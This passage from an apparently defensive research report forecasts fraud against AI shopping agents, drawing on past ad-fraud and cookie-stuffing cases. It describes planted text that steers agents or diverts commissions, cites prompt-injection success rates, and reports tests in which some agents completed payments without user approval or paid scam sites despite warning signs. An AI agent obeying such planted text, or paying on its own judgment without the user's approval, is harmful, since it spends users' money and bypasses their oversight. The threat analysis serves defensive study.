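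Who earns the commission probably depends on which browser the agent uses. If it works in the user's own browser, it uses whatever affiliate cookies are already there, legitimate or stuffed. If it works in a fresh browser on its developer's computers, those cookies are missing, and a reviewer who convinced the user last week earns no commission. In both cases the agent can pick up new cookies from the pages it opens. It may open dozens of pages for one purchase, and a hidden affiliate link works on its browser much as it does on a person's.

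Conventional cookie stuffers can profit from AI shopping agents without manipulating the AI. Most of the agent orders that Forter tracked in late November 2026 went through ordinary store pages, so they were probably exposed to cookie stuffing.

Orders placed through a commerce protocol may involve no browser cookie. Paying affiliates for those orders would then require another identifier, such as an affiliate ID attached to the order. To steal the commission, a thief would need to influence whoever writes that ID. The agent's developer is well placed to write it, and would then have the same temptation to take affiliates' commissions as the maker of a shopping extension, because its software is present at every checkout. There is no evidence so far that any developer has abused this position.

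A dishonest affiliate could also plant text that persuades an agent to use the affiliate's link, perhaps by promising a discount. The text would not need to change which product the agent buys, so it could closely fit the user's request, and an agent is more likely to obey text that does. Requiring the user to approve the order would not do much to prevent this, because the order itself would be correct.

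Agents may also make stuffing harder to detect. Snyder and Kanich's rule depends partly on speed, and an agent can legitimately read a page and move on in under two seconds.

Purchases by AI agents still generated little commission to steal in 2026. Even if agents handled $26 million of purchases on Black Friday, the higher of the two rough estimates given earlier, and every order carried a 5% commission, the total would be $1.3 million, less than a tenth of what Hogan alone collected in about 18 months.

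### When cookie stuffing reached each stage

| Stage | Date | How firmly the date is known |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A payable event at scale | Between 1996, when Amazon opened its affiliate programme, and 2006 | Well for the end of the range, when eBay was paying millions to single affiliates |
| 2. First abuse for profit | By May 2006, and possibly by 2002 | Well for 2006, from a guilty plea; 2002 rests on Dunning's own account |
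| 3. Tools or services on sale | Unknown | Dunning wrote the code himself, so that case gives no date |
| 4. Divided labour and large, repeatable income | Large income by 2007; divided labour not shown | Fairly well for the income, though the fraudulent share is uncertain |
| 5. Structural defence or conviction | Guilty plea in April 2013, prison sentences in 2014 | Well documented; last-click attribution was still standard in 2026 |

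Cookie stuffing only partly fits the fourth stage. Dunning took at least $200,000 in about a year using only two free programs and an affiliate account, while the DNSChanger group used infected computers and front companies. Commission fraud against agents could likewise become profitable before there is any visible trade in tools, so a forecaster who watches only criminal marketplaces might notice it late.

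## Fake audiences for display and video advertising

An advertiser that pays per view owes money as soon as an ad loads, even if nobody clicks or buys anything. A fraudster can have a computer load ads all day, but must make advertisers believe that a person was watching, preferably on a website where ads are expensive.

### How an auction sells one view

Suppose somebody opens a news article that has room for a video ad. Code on the page sends an advertising company a request to fill the space. The company offers the space on an exchange, which is an automated marketplace. The exchange sends buyers a bid request, a short message giving the page's address and the device's type, rough location and internet address. The advertisers' software replies with prices and the exchange picks a winner, all within a fraction of a second. The winning ad then loads.

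An ad sale may pass through several companies between the advertiser and the website. At $10 per thousand views, the advertiser pays one cent per view. If three middlemen each keep 20% of what reaches them, the website gets about half a cent. No advertiser would investigate a one-cent purchase, and its software has no time to inspect the page. The software relies on the description of the page in the bid request, which comes from the seller's side.

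A fraudster can fake an ad's audience by sending bots to a real website. They can also use domain spoofing, which means falsely stating in a bid request that an ad will appear on a particular site. For example, they might sell space on a worthless page as if it belonged to a famous newspaper. A fraudster who combines the two methods doesn't need real readers or articles.

In 2016, spoofing was easy to get away with. According to AdExchanger's *White Ops Blows The Lid Off A $1 Billion-Plus Russian Botnet*, publishers had no authorised reseller programmes, so buyers were used to unfamiliar companies selling space on well-known sites. (Publishers and exchanges now post lists of authorised sellers, in files called ads.txt and sellers.json.)

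Video was a more attractive target than display because it pays more. A study of 36 large advertisers by the security company White Ops and an advertisers' association found that bots accounted for 11% of display ad views and 23% of video ad views, AdExchanger reported.

### Methbot

Aleksandr Zhukov, a Russian national, ran Media Methane, a company that other advertising networks paid to place ads on websites. Between September 2014 and December 2016, in a scheme that became known as Methbot, the company loaded the ads on blank pages instead. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian Cybercriminal Sentenced to 10 Years in Prison* describes how Zhukov rented more than 2,000 servers in commercial data centres and spoofed the domains of more than 6,000 publishers, including The New York Times.

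People rarely watch videos from a data centre, so the servers' internet addresses could have exposed the fraud. Zhukov leased more than 765,000 addresses and registered them under the names of major US internet providers, so advertising companies that looked up an address in the usual databases would find what appeared to be a household. His programmers also made the servers imitate people by moving a mouse, stopping videos midway and appearing to be logged in to Facebook.

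Because Zhukov used rented servers, he did not have to keep infecting new computers. But anyone who obtained the list of addresses could block the whole operation. White Ops first noticed Methbot in September 2015, a year after it began, when it was still small. Its volume rose sharply in October 2016, and White Ops published the addresses that December, the month the scheme ended.

Punishment took much longer. Authorities arrested Zhukov in Bulgaria in 2018, and a US jury convicted him in May 2021. That November a judge sentenced him to ten years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $3.8 million.

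### What Methbot really earned

White Ops estimated that Methbot was costing advertisers $3 million to $5 million a day. Prosecutors established a total of just over $7 million for the scheme's 27 months, an amount Methbot would have exceeded within three days at White Ops' rate.

The company had multiplied the number of fake views by a typical price. MarTech's *White Ops reports biggest ad fraud botnet found yet* gives 200 million to 300 million views a day and an average price of $13.04 per thousand:

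200 million × $13.04 ÷ 1,000 = $2.6 million a day

300 million × $13.04 ÷ 1,000 = $3.9 million a day

Reaching $5 million would take over 380 million views a day, more than the published range. Krebs on Security (2016) describes the calculation as an estimate of potential earnings, and this is probably the main reason it was so far off. It assumes that advertisers paid for every fake view, and paid as much as for a real view on the real site. Methbot kept up its high volume for about eleven weeks, long enough for some 15 billion views at the low end of that range. Even if it earned all of its $7 million in those weeks, that is less than 50 cents per thousand views.

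The $7 million is a minimum, because prosecutors count only what they can document. But they also found that Zhukov kept 75% of the proceeds, or more than $4.8 million, which implies proceeds of roughly $6.4 million and makes a large hidden income unlikely. Advertisers may have lost more than that, because middlemen would have taken a share before the money reached Zhukov. But even if middlemen had kept three quarters of what advertisers spent, the advertisers' loss would be about $26 million, compared with White Ops' lower estimate of more than $200 million over the eleven weeks.

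White Ops' technical findings proved much more accurate, since a security company can see traffic even though it usually can't see who paid for it. White Ops counted nearly 600,000 forged addresses and over 6,000 spoofed publishers, both close to the figures prosecutors gave after the trial.

Some people in the industry doubted the estimate from the start. *Was Methbot's Financial Impact Grossly Exaggerated?* (Zac, 2017), a post from a rival security company, quotes Mike Zaneis, the head of the industry's anti-fraud body, as saying there was "not a chance" that Methbot took millions a day. Some large exchanges also reported little or no exposure, according to AdExchanger's *Exchanges Downplay Methbot's Impact, But The Fallout Will Extend Into 2017*, though exchanges have an obvious reason to play down fraud. In Fortune (2016), Jason Kint, the head of a publishers' association, noted that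 Methbot's supposed income was about equal to the combined daily video revenue of the association's 80 members, which should have raised more suspicion than it did.

Other publications spread the estimate anyway. Two days after White Ops published its report, Intel's *Biggest Cybercriminal Ad-Fraud Rakes in Millions per Day* (2016) put Methbot's income over the past few months at $180 million. Five years later, MediaPost's *'Methbot' Digital Ad Fraudster Gets 10-Year Prison Term* repeated the figure of $3 million to $5 million a day alongside the $7 million total. It attributed both to the Justice Department, but the department's announcement of the sentence contains only the total.

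White Ops sold protection against ad fraud, and its chief executive called its published research "substantive marketing", according to Digiday's *The fraud fighter*. This doesn't suggest that the company made up its data, but vendors have little reason to choose the lower price when they convert traffic into dollars, and reporters have little reason to ask about that choice.

A vendor's count of machines or fake views is fairly good evidence for forecasters, but its loss figure is better treated as an upper limit until somebody traces the payments. The $346 million estimate for the TDSS/TDL4 botnet deserves some of the same doubt, although Chen and colleagues assumed a much lower price, about $2 per thousand views. Estimates of losses from attacks on shopping agents will probably also come from companies selling protection.

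### 3ve

Sergey Ovsyannikov, whom prosecutors accused of helping Zhukov, ran a second fake advertising network, 3ve (pronounced "Eve"), with two other men from December 2015 to October 2018. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two International Cybercriminal Rings Dismantled and Eight Defendants Indicted* reports that 3ve used more than 1.7 million infected computers in homes and businesses.

The operators still invented the websites, but ordinary people's computers now loaded the ads in hidden browser windows. These computers had real household or office IP addresses, so the operators didn't have to forge registrations. They also checked whether security companies had flagged a computer for fraud.

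People who knew Methbot's weakness probably built 3ve to be harder to block. 3ve started 15 months after Methbot and a year before White Ops exposed Methbot, so it was not a reaction to the exposure.

The indictment alleges that businesses paid more than $29 million for 3ve's fake views. That is about $850,000 a month, compared with $260,000 for Methbot. It is also about $17 per infected computer, compared with about $3.50 for the DNSChanger group, which made its money from redirected searches and ads. No jury tested the $29 million figure. Two of the defendants pleaded guilty, according to CyberScoop's *Aleksandr Zhukov, self-described 'king of fraud,' is sentenced to 10 years*, which treats 3ve and Methbot as a single scheme.

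White Ops reported that 3ve sent 3 billion to 12 billion requests a day to sell ads. If 3 billion of those had turned into views at Methbot's supposed price of $13 per thousand, 3ve would have taken $39 million a day, more than prosecutors alleged it took in its whole existence. Evidently very few requests led to a payment close to that price.

Malaysian authorities arrested Ovsyannikov in October 2018, and the FBI then seized the domains that directed the infected computers. During its investigation, the FBI also found another ad fraud operation that combined servers in Germany with infected computers in the United States, so at least one other group was evidently using similar methods by then.

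### Devices sold already infected

Someone running a botnet like 3ve's has to keep infecting computers, because owners clean or replace them. A manufacturer or supplier can avoid that work by installing the malicious software before the device is sold.

HUMAN Security, formerly White Ops, found this in 2023 in cheap Android devices, mostly TV boxes. It called the operation BADBOX and observed about 74,000 devices with a backdoor, a hidden way for outsiders to install software. HUMAN Security's *Satori Perspectives* (2025) reports that the associated ad fraud software ran on a wider set of 280,000 and produced up to 9 billion bid requests a day. The operators gave up the ad fraud after HUMAN began blocking the traffic.

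They were back with BADBOX 2.0 by March 2025, when HUMAN counted more than a million infected devices. That July, Google's *We're taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet* (2025) put the number at over 10 million. The new version made money in several ways. Infected boxes loaded hidden ads on nearly 1,000 gaming websites, whose owners collected the money. The boxes also clicked on ads elsewhere, and the operators could sell access to their internet connections.

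Services that sell such connections, called residential proxies, send a customer's traffic through a household's internet connection so that it appears to come from that home. An ad fraudster can use one to get a believable home IP address, which Zhukov had to forge. Proxies also give botnet owners income that does not depend on advertising. Krebs on Security (2025) reports that the operators of Aisuru, a botnet known for knocking websites offline, adapted it for the quieter and more sustainable business of renting out hundreds of thousands of devices to proxy services.

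By 2026, at least one manufacturer was apparently selling access to its own devices. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* (2026) concludes with high confidence that Videostrong, a maker of Android TV boxes, deliberately built a backdoor into more than 1.3 million of them. Videostrong then sold access to criminal customers and loaded their software onto the boxes, so those customers could commit ad fraud without infecting devices themselves.

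*Google bans Videostrong over backdoor it built into 1.3 million TV boxes* (Rijo, 2026) describes two of the customers' programs. One reported views of ads that never appeared on any screen, and the other opened hidden browser windows and scrolled, clicked and played videos in them. Google's certification tests missed the backdoor because the malicious code loaded only after the owner first switched on the box. Google did not name any advertiser, network or exchange that paid for the traffic, so the customers' income is unknown. Its report does not include a response from Videostrong.

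Google and its partners dismantled that botnet in late October 2026, and on 18 November HUMAN Security's *HUMAN Disrupts BADBOX 3.0* (2026) announced action against another. *Infected TV boxes in BADBOX 3.0 rent out their owners' home internet* (Zorz, 2026) reports that this second botnet peaked at about 40 billion bid requests a day, more than 4% of all the internet television traffic that HUMAN observed. Each box runs video ads in a hidden window. Its bid requests name popular streaming apps that it is not running, which is domain spoofing adapted to apps. Other software on the boxes connects them to eleven proxy networks.

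Converting 40 billion requests into a loss figure could be misleading, as 3ve shows. If 3ve had sent 3 billion requests a day throughout its existence, its alleged $29 million would work out at about one cent per thousand requests. At that rate, BADBOX 3.0 would have brought in just under $400,000 on a peak day, whereas a rate of $13 per thousand would give an absurd $520 million. The one-cent rate is only a rough guide because 3ve probably took time to reach its full volume, in which case the actual rate was higher.

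Ordinary shoppers buy much of the equipment used to fake ad audiences. Krebs on Security's *Is Your Android TV Streaming Box Part of a Botnet?* (2025) found one suspect brand of streaming box on sale at Best Buy and Walmart for around $400. Fake websites to carry the ads have also become cheaper to create. In Krebs on Security's *Read This Before You Buy That TV Streaming Stick* (2026), a researcher describes streaming sticks whose software made them look like mobile phones and clicked on ads on AI-generated sites.

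Criminals who want to steer shopping agents have less use for these infected devices, because the agents are real visitors and come to the seller's page by themselves. The criminals could still use the devices to post fake reviews or open many seller accounts.

### How long each adaptation took

| Scheme | Known dates | Source of the machines | What the fraudsters invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methbot | September 2014 – December 2016 | Rented servers with forged home addresses | Viewers and websites |
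| 3ve | December 2015 – October 2018 | Home and business computers infected after purchase | Viewers and websites |
| BADBOX | Found in 2023 | Devices sold with a backdoor | Viewers |
| BADBOX 2.0 | Exposed in March 2025 | The same, plus infected apps | Viewers and clicks, partly on sites built to collect the money |
| BADBOX 3.0 | Exposed in November 2026 | Devices sold with the software | Viewers and the apps they were supposedly using |

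The move from rented servers to infected computers took 15 months. After HUMAN exposed the first BADBOX, its operators took at most about two years to build a larger version. The next change may have been quicker. HUMAN believes one of the proxy networks in BADBOX 3.0 is a renamed network from 2.0. Its new domain was registered in March 2026, a year after 2.0 was exposed and eight months after Google announced its lawsuit.

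The five years between the end of 3ve and the discovery of BADBOX do not measure how quickly criminals adapt, because nothing connects the two groups and infected devices may have been on sale long before anyone noticed them.

### When fake audiences reached each stage

| Stage | Date | How firmly the date is known |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A payable event at scale | About 2009, as real-time auctions began to spread | Roughly: websites sold views in other ways before that |
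| 2. First abuse for profit | By 2011 at the latest | Fairly well: TDSS/TDL4 was then producing fake views, but earlier cases are likely |
| 3. Tools or services on sale | By December 2016 at the latest | Poorly: publishers were already buying fake traffic, some of them knowingly |
| 4. Divided labour and large, repeatable income | Between 2011 and 2016 | Well for Methbot, from a trial; the income of TDSS/TDL4 is only an estimate |
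| 5. Structural defence or conviction | Public lists of authorised sellers from 2017; a jury conviction in May 2021 | Well documented, though large schemes continued after both |

Fake audiences therefore took two to seven years to industrialise, compared with four to eight for click fraud after AdSense opened. They probably developed a little faster because criminals already had botnets and front companies from click fraud.

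## When an attack on shopping agents pays

Click fraud, cookie stuffing and fake audiences grew because fraudsters earned more from each click, commission or view than it cost them. Google expects criminals to make the same calculation about AI agents. Its researchers think attacks are becoming more profitable, because more capable agents are worth more to hijack and attackers can use AI to automate their work. A simple model of a criminal's income shows what a defence would have to change.

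### One million visits

Income = agent visits × share able to pay × success rate × gain per success × share kept

The share able to pay includes only agents that can complete a payment without a person checking it. The share kept is what remains after refunds, disputed charges and frozen accounts. The attacker has to cover three costs from this income: getting agents to visit, building the attack, and cashing out.

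Suppose a thief plants text that tries to make agents buy a $40 gift card for the thief. A million agents visit, 10% of them can pay unsupervised, the text works on 0.5% of those, and the thief keeps 40% of the money:

1,000,000 × 10% × 0.5% × $40 × 40% = $8,000

That is 500 thefts and an income of 0.8 cents a visit, before costs.

Only the success rate has a related measurement. In tests by Khodayari and colleagues, closed-source commercial models followed planted instructions in 5 of 800 runs, or 0.6%, but they were summarising pages rather than shopping. The thief chooses the gain, and the other three inputs are guesses. The 10% is generous for 2026, when the best-known products asked users to approve each purchase.

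Daswani and Stoppelman did the same kind of calculation for the Clickbot.A botnet. Their upper limit of $50,000 for two million clicks is 2.5 cents a click, compared with about 10 cents for ZeroAccess. These figures are advertisers' losses, and the criminals earned less. The operators of ZeroAccess would have earned 4.9 cents a click if two middlemen had each taken 30% in turn, or 0.7 cents if the operators had received only 7%, the share that Chen and colleagues assumed for TDSS/TDL4.

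An attack on agents could therefore earn about as much per visit as a botnet earned per click, at least at the low end. Getting the visits is harder, because the thief has to wait for agents to arrive, whereas ZeroAccess produced roughly a million clicks a day on command. The rough spending estimates for Black Friday 2026 imply that agents placed between 20,000 and 120,000 orders in the United States that day. If they opened ten pages for each order, they opened between 200,000 and 1.2 million pages. The thief in the example needs 100,000 visits from agents that can pay, which would be between 8% and 50% of those pages.

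### Changing one input at a time

The model multiplies its inputs, so halving any one of them halves the income. But some inputs could plausibly change much more than others. Each row below changes one input and keeps the rest the same.

| Input | In the example | Lower value | Higher value | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent visits | 1,000,000 | 100,000: $800 | 10,000,000: $80,000 | Assumed |
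| Share able to pay | 10% | 1%: $800 | 50%: $40,000 | Assumed |
| Success rate | 0.5% | 0.1%: $1,600 | 11%: $176,000 | Higher value measured in a test of fake websites |
| Gain per success | $40 | $3: $600 | $218: $43,600 | Price of the fake software licence; average agent order |
| Share kept | 40% | 5%: $1,000 | 90%: $18,000 | Assumed |

The success rate has the widest range because it depends so much on the method. The 11% comes from *ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tested agents on scam websites originally made for people. It was the lowest rate among the six models tested, and the highest was 35%.

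The inputs also affect one another. A thief who raises the price from $40 to $218 will probably face more disputes. If the share the thief keeps then falls from 40% to 5%, income is $5,450, less than in the original example.

Defenders can best reduce payment theft by lowering the share of agents able to pay and the share of stolen money that attackers keep. If the attack's success rate falls, attackers can restore it by rewriting the text that manipulates the agent, but rewriting will not help if the user has to approve an itemised order or the bank returns the money.

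### What the attacker has to spend

Building a fake shop costs almost nothing. For Guardio's *Scamlexity*, a test of AI browsers by a company that sells scam protection, researchers made an imitation Walmart store in about ten seconds with a single request to an AI website builder. A researcher quoted in the University of Virginia's *AI makes it easier to code websites including ones that scam consumers* says cheap sites also let scammers be less aggressive, sending fewer unsolicited messages and buying advertisements aimed at people who already like a brand.

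Buying ads to attract agents would lose money in the gift card example. At an illustrative $1 a click, a million visits would cost $1 million and bring in $8,000. Even with the success rates that Wu and colleagues measured, the thief would earn only 18 to 56 cents a visit. But if every visiting agent could pay without the user's approval, the thief would earn $1.76 a visit even at the lowest of those rates, and the ads would be profitable. Asking users to approve purchases therefore stops individual thefts and also makes it unprofitable to advertise to agents.

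Cashing out is often the hardest step. Pearce and colleagues call it a "single point of vulnerability" and note that payments can also help investigators identify the criminals, so fake shops have to move quickly. Silent Push's *GhostVendors Exposed* describes operators who aim for quick cash-outs and use many domains, because social networks and others soon block their sites.

The payment method also affects whether an attack is profitable. Guardio cites US Federal Trade Commission data showing that more than $4 billion of reported scam losses in 2025 went through bank transfers or cryptocurrency, which are generally harder to reverse than card payments. Thieves can't use either method with an agent that can pay only by card, although how much a victim recovers still depends on refund and liability rules.

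### Steering, commission diversion and theft

The same million visits can be worth very different amounts to a seller, a dishonest affiliate and a thief. In the table, all three have 100,000 potential purchases and a 0.5% success rate, so each attacker succeeds 500 times. The share each attacker keeps is an assumption.

| Attack | Gain per success | Share kept | Income | What a defence can best reduce |
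|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering by a real seller | $40 profit on a $200 coffee machine | 95% | $19,000 | Success rate, or visits to the listing |
| Commission diversion | $10.90, or 5% of a $218 order | 90% | $4,905 | Share kept, if the network withholds the commission |
| Payment theft | $40 gift card | 40% | $8,000 | Share able to pay, and share kept |

The seller keeps nearly all the money, because only a few buyers will return a working coffee machine. The main victim is the competitor who would otherwise have made the sale and who has no way of knowing about it.

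Steering can also pay at a very low success rate. The seller already has a product, a listing and a way to take payment, so the only extra cost is the text that steers the agent. If the text costs $500, the seller needs about 14 extra sales to cover it, or one in every 7,000 potential purchases. A thief who spends $5,000 on websites and cash-out needs 313 successful thefts to break even, or one in every 320 potential purchases.

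The seller earns the same $40 if an agent only recommends the coffee machine and a person buys it, so the agent doesn't need to be able to pay. For steering, the second input in the model is therefore the share of visits that lead to a purchase by either the agent or a person, which was already substantial in 2026.

Commission diversion looks weakest in the table because the affiliate gets only a small percentage of each order. But a cookie stuffer does not have to manipulate the model, so the success rate could be higher. At 2% instead of 0.5%, the affiliate would earn $19,620, slightly more than the seller. An affiliate network can withhold the money if it notices the diversion in time, as Awin did when it suspended payments to Honey.

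Payment theft is the only one of the three that gives the user a clear reason to complain. It may succeed much more often than 0.5% of the time and still earn little if the thief cannot keep the proceeds.

### Whether criminals need a new method

Fake shops already make money from people, so criminals may see no reason to develop anything specifically for agents. *BogusBazaar* (Marx, 2024) describes a network that had used more than 75,000 domains and taken over a million orders since 2021, worth more than $50 million. The network collected less than that because some payments failed, but it also stole card details to use elsewhere. When a payment company blocked one of its payment pages for fraud, the network could replace the page without changing the shop.

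Larger networks of fake shops have appeared since. Malwarebytes' *More than 100,000 fake stores are out to steal your card details* (2026) reports that researchers linked 118,787 domains to one called DoppelCart. ThaiCERT's *DoppelCart Fake Online Store Network Uses More Than 119,000 Domains* (2026) reports that more than 105,000 of the network's shops were still active in September 2026, but cautions that this is not a count of victims. Bitdefender found that many fake-shop operations now have advertising budgets and adapt their sites to different countries.

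A criminal who can run a shop like these has little reason to spend time on hidden instructions that might earn 0.8 cents a visit. Daswani and Stoppelman raised a similar question about click fraud in 2007, when it was unclear whether a botnet could earn as much from clicking ads as from recording passwords.

This is a good argument against expecting a rush into prompt injection, but it doesn't make agents safe. Agents can also visit a fake shop built for people, with no extra work for the scammer. Wu and colleagues found one in 2026 through the top sponsored result in a Google search for a television on wheels. The advertisement led to an imitation of the supermarket ALDI, which does not sell such a television. An agent shopping for one could have followed the same link, and the scammer would have paid for that click as for any other.

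Wu and colleagues rebuilt 363 reported scam websites and gave each agent an ordinary task on them, such as buying a product or booking a rental. The agents paid more readily than they gave away passwords or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. One sent a $150 deposit to a private owner although the site stated that the deposit would not count towards the rental. Some agents noticed a warning sign but carried on, apparently because they took the user's request as permission to accept the site's terms.

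The same models recognised between 88% and 100% of the scam sites when asked whether a site was legitimate. They evidently had most of the information they needed but often failed to use it while carrying out a task. A one-sentence warning reduced deceptions but also made the agents less likely to complete purchases on legitimate sites.

These rates could be too high for real shopping, because every test began with the agent already on the scam site and no user had to approve the payment. They could also be too low, because every site showed some sign of the fraud before the agent paid, and the researchers had to add that sign to about half of the sites. A fake shop outside the tests may look normal until the goods fail to arrive.

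Guardio's test of Perplexity's Comet browser, a commercial product, gave similarly mixed results. When the researchers asked Comet to buy an Apple Watch from the imitation Walmart store, it sometimes refused and sometimes left the checkout to the user. In other runs, it filled in the saved address and card details and completed the order without asking. Guardio does not report how often each outcome occurred.

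Hidden instructions might even make a fake shop less effective. In experiments by Khodayari and colleagues, closed-source models pointed out the planted instruction in 25% of runs, far more often than they obeyed it. A scammer whose shop already deceives at least one agent in ten would gain very little from adding hidden instructions, and could lose sales by arousing suspicion.

Agents would have added almost nothing to the income of a network like BogusBazaar in 2026. BogusBazaar took roughly 330,000 orders a year, worth about $17 million. If agents had placed one in 6,150 of those orders, the lowest estimate of their share on Black Friday, they would have placed about 54, worth $2,700. At 1%, they would have placed 3,300, worth about $170,000. But this income would grow with agent shopping even if the scammers did nothing new, so the first large losses may well come from ordinary fake shops,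 which a forecaster who counts only planted instructions would miss.

Hidden instructions would become more useful to thieves if agents bought only from sellers with verified identities. Thieves could no longer rely on fake shops and would have to reach agents through reviews, listings or other text on genuine ones.

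## Who specialises in what

A thief who wants to reach agents through genuine shop pages needs seller accounts, believable reviews, text that manipulates current models and a way to keep the money. Few people are good at obtaining all of these. In earlier frauds, criminals could buy much of what they lacked from specialists, and most of those specialists will probably have counterparts in fraud against shopping agents.

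### How earlier fraud divided the work

Email spammers in the 1990s ran the whole business themselves, including storing and shipping the goods. *Framing Dependencies Introduced by Underground Commoditization* (Thomas, Huang and colleagues, 2015) describes how suppliers later took over much of that work. In its example, a spammer who wants to sell imitation handbags on Twitter buys fake accounts from a merchant. The merchant pays for proxies, workers who solve CAPTCHAs, and phone numbers that can receive verification codes. Other suppliers provide the web address and hosting. When somebody buys a handbag, an affiliate programme takes the card payment, arranges delivery and pays the spammer a share.

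Only the handbag sale brings in money from outside the criminal world. Thomas and colleagues call such an activity a profit centre, and a business that sells to other criminals a support centre. A support centre can survive only while some profit centre earns enough to pay it. Suppliers to people who attack agents should therefore be scarce until the attacks make money, unless somebody else pays the suppliers.

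The table gives prices from the early 2010s. The prices for infected computers come from *Measuring Pay-per-Install* (Caballero, Grier and colleagues, 2011), and the rest come from Thomas and colleagues.

| Specialist | What the buyer got | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Seller of infected machines | The buyer's program on 1,000 computers | $100–180 in the US and UK, $7–8 in the cheapest countries |
| Proxy seller | A month's use of 15,000–30,000 internet addresses | $250 |
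| Toolmaker | A year's use of software that infects visitors to a web page | About $1,500 |
| Account seller | 1,000 Google accounts verified by phone | $80–500 |
| Freelance writer | One article in English | $2–4 |
| Promoter | One sale of spam-advertised goods | 30–50% commission |

At these prices, 1,000 Google accounts, a month of proxies and 100 articles would have cost between $530 and $1,150. A fraudster could therefore buy the inputs cheaply, even if combining them profitably was expensive.

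Sellers of infected machines used a system called pay-per-install, in which a client supplied a program and paid for each computer the seller installed it on. Many sellers paid affiliates for each computer they infected. Caballero and colleagues infiltrated four pay-per-install services and found that the operators of 12 of the 20 most widespread malware families bought installs from such services.

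These sellers also had to test their product. A service checked that antivirus software did not recognise its installer and told clients and affiliates not to use free online scanners, which often passed samples to antivirus companies. Clients disguised their own programs again every 11 days on average, some of them twice a day.

Pay-per-install sellers had a conflict of interest with their clients, who could do little about it. A seller earned more by installing several clients' programs on the same computer, but each extra program made the owner more likely to notice and clean the machine.

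In click fraud, traffic resellers stood between the botnets and the advertising companies, buying clicks from many sources and selling them on. Pearce and colleagues mention that Serpent, the ZeroAccess botnet's software for redirecting people's searches, was linked to MagicTraffic, a click-fraud affiliate programme. The botnet's operators may therefore have left some of the selling to others.

Cash-out was a separate trade too. Thomas and colleagues found preliminary evidence that the people who stole card details were often not the people who turned them into money. Those who cashed out relied on "money mules", who received goods or transfers and sent them on. Many mules were reportedly victims themselves, recruited through advertisements for well-paid work from home.

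van Wegberg, Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues (2018), in *Plug and Prey?*, measured what criminals sold to one another on eight anonymous online markets between 2011 and 2017. Cash-out products brought in $7.9 million of roughly $8.5 million, or 93%. But the category is broad, and its best-selling products were card numbers and stolen card details, which the buyer still had to use. It also included PayPal accounts, currency exchange and guides to getting refunds from Amazon.

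### Promoters for hire

Affiliate networks matter most for steering, because they already pay strangers to influence what people buy. A merchant lists an offer with a network, and affiliates promote it however they can. *Partnërka in Crime* (Le Pochat, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) studies deceptive affiliate marketing, using offers collected from 23 public search engines that help affiliates find products to promote.

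Between March 2020 and September 2024, the researchers recorded 449,891 offers from 1,165 networks. Many were for products such as useless diet supplements, dating sites with fake profiles and fraudulent investment platforms. The total probably includes some honest products, because the researchers preferred to keep a doubtful offer rather than lose a deceptive one. It counts the offers merchants advertised to affiliates and doesn't measure sales.

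The median commission was $0.50 for an app install, $80 for a sale of a "keto" diet product and $582.50 for offers with "Bitcoin" in the name. The Bitcoin commission was more than twice the $250 that a new customer usually had to deposit, presumably because the merchants expected to take much more from each victim later. By comparison, an affiliate on 5% commission earns $10.90 from an average agent order of $218. A dishonest affiliate who learned to steer AI recommendations would therefore have good reason to steer them towards bad products.

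This business is fairly concentrated. 47 networks carried half the offers, and one of the largest, Algo Affiliates, advertises that it has over 100,000 affiliates. Smaller networks come and go, with 639 appearing and 544 disappearing during the study.

The division of labour also spreads the blame. If a customer complains about a false claim, the merchant and the affiliate can blame each other, and the network can say that it only tracked the sale. Most of these companies work in the open. Le Pochat and colleagues found no offers for illegal medicines or counterfeit goods on the public search engines, though earlier researchers had found affiliates promoting both. Such offers may be too obviously illegal to advertise there.

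Beginners often start with low-paying offers, which are said to be easier to sell and less regulated. Le Pochat and colleagues suggest that some later "graduate" to more harmful scams. This is plausible, but they tracked offers, so they could not follow individual affiliates.

### The likely roles around agents

In the table, "inferred" means that the case for a role rests on its parallel with earlier fraud.

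| Role | Closest earlier trade | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Marketers who sell steering | Affiliates and search-ranking services | Observed |
| Operators of fake shops | The same operators, selling to people | Observed against people; one vendor reports a shift towards agents |
| Suppliers of aged sites and reviews | Sellers of hijacked websites, accounts and fake ratings | Observed against people; use against agents inferred |
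| Testers who check content against current models | Pay-per-install services checking against antivirus software | Inferred |
| Brokers of agent accounts | Sellers of fake and stolen accounts | Inferred |
| Cash-out through gift cards or refunds | Sellers of vouchers and refund guides | Observed in other frauds; one vendor describes untested scenarios for agents |

**Marketers who sell steering** include the GEO sellers exposed in China. The makers of the free tools that Microsoft traced can fill the same role. A paid service has much the same conflict of interest as pay-per-install. An agency can promise first place to five makers of coffee machines, but an AI agent can put only one first. In *Toolflation*, sellers who all optimised their descriptions ended up copying one another, and the buyers' choices became almost random. An agency's early clients may gain a lot, while later ones may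 pay mainly to avoid falling behind.

**Operators of fake shops** need no new skills to receive an agent's order. Payments Dive (2025) reports that Recorded Future, a security company owned by Mastercard, found criminals using a network of fake online shops and sham marketing to take people's payments and data. Visa claims that such groups are turning to agents. According to Digital Commerce 360, Visa warned of artificial websites, imitation brands and fake customer-service agents, and of criminals manipulating how an agent finds the "best" deal. Visa's analysis dates from November 2025, when few agents could buy anything, so it is better read as an early warning than as a count of attacks.

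**Suppliers of aged sites and reviews** sell customers a history they lack. An aged site has existed long enough to look established. Thomas and colleagues describe criminals hijacking websites for their search rankings, and a trade in Amazon and Yelp reviews. Both should appeal to anyone trying to influence an agent that finds products through search and reads reviews. But nobody knew whether buying fake popularity paid off even when the targets were people, and an agent may give reviews more or less weight than a person does.

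**Testers** would check whether a text or image still works after a developer updates its model. Steering is harder to sell without this kind of check, because clients want to know what they are paying for. But testing may never become a separate profession, since the attack program in *SCI-Defense* tested its texts automatically, and a marketing agency could run similar checks itself and describe them to clients as measurement. Testers also risk exposing their material, because a commercial model's developer may see whatever they submit, just as free virus scanners may share uploaded malware with security companies.

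**Brokers of agent accounts** could sell stolen accounts that have a connected shop and a saved card. The buyer wouldn't have to deceive the agent, because it would treat them as its user. ChatGPT Wallet's face or fingerprint check should make a stolen password much less useful. An earlier kind of check, phone verification, raised the price of Google accounts from about $30 to as much as $500 per thousand, although sellers later found cheaper ways to obtain phone numbers.

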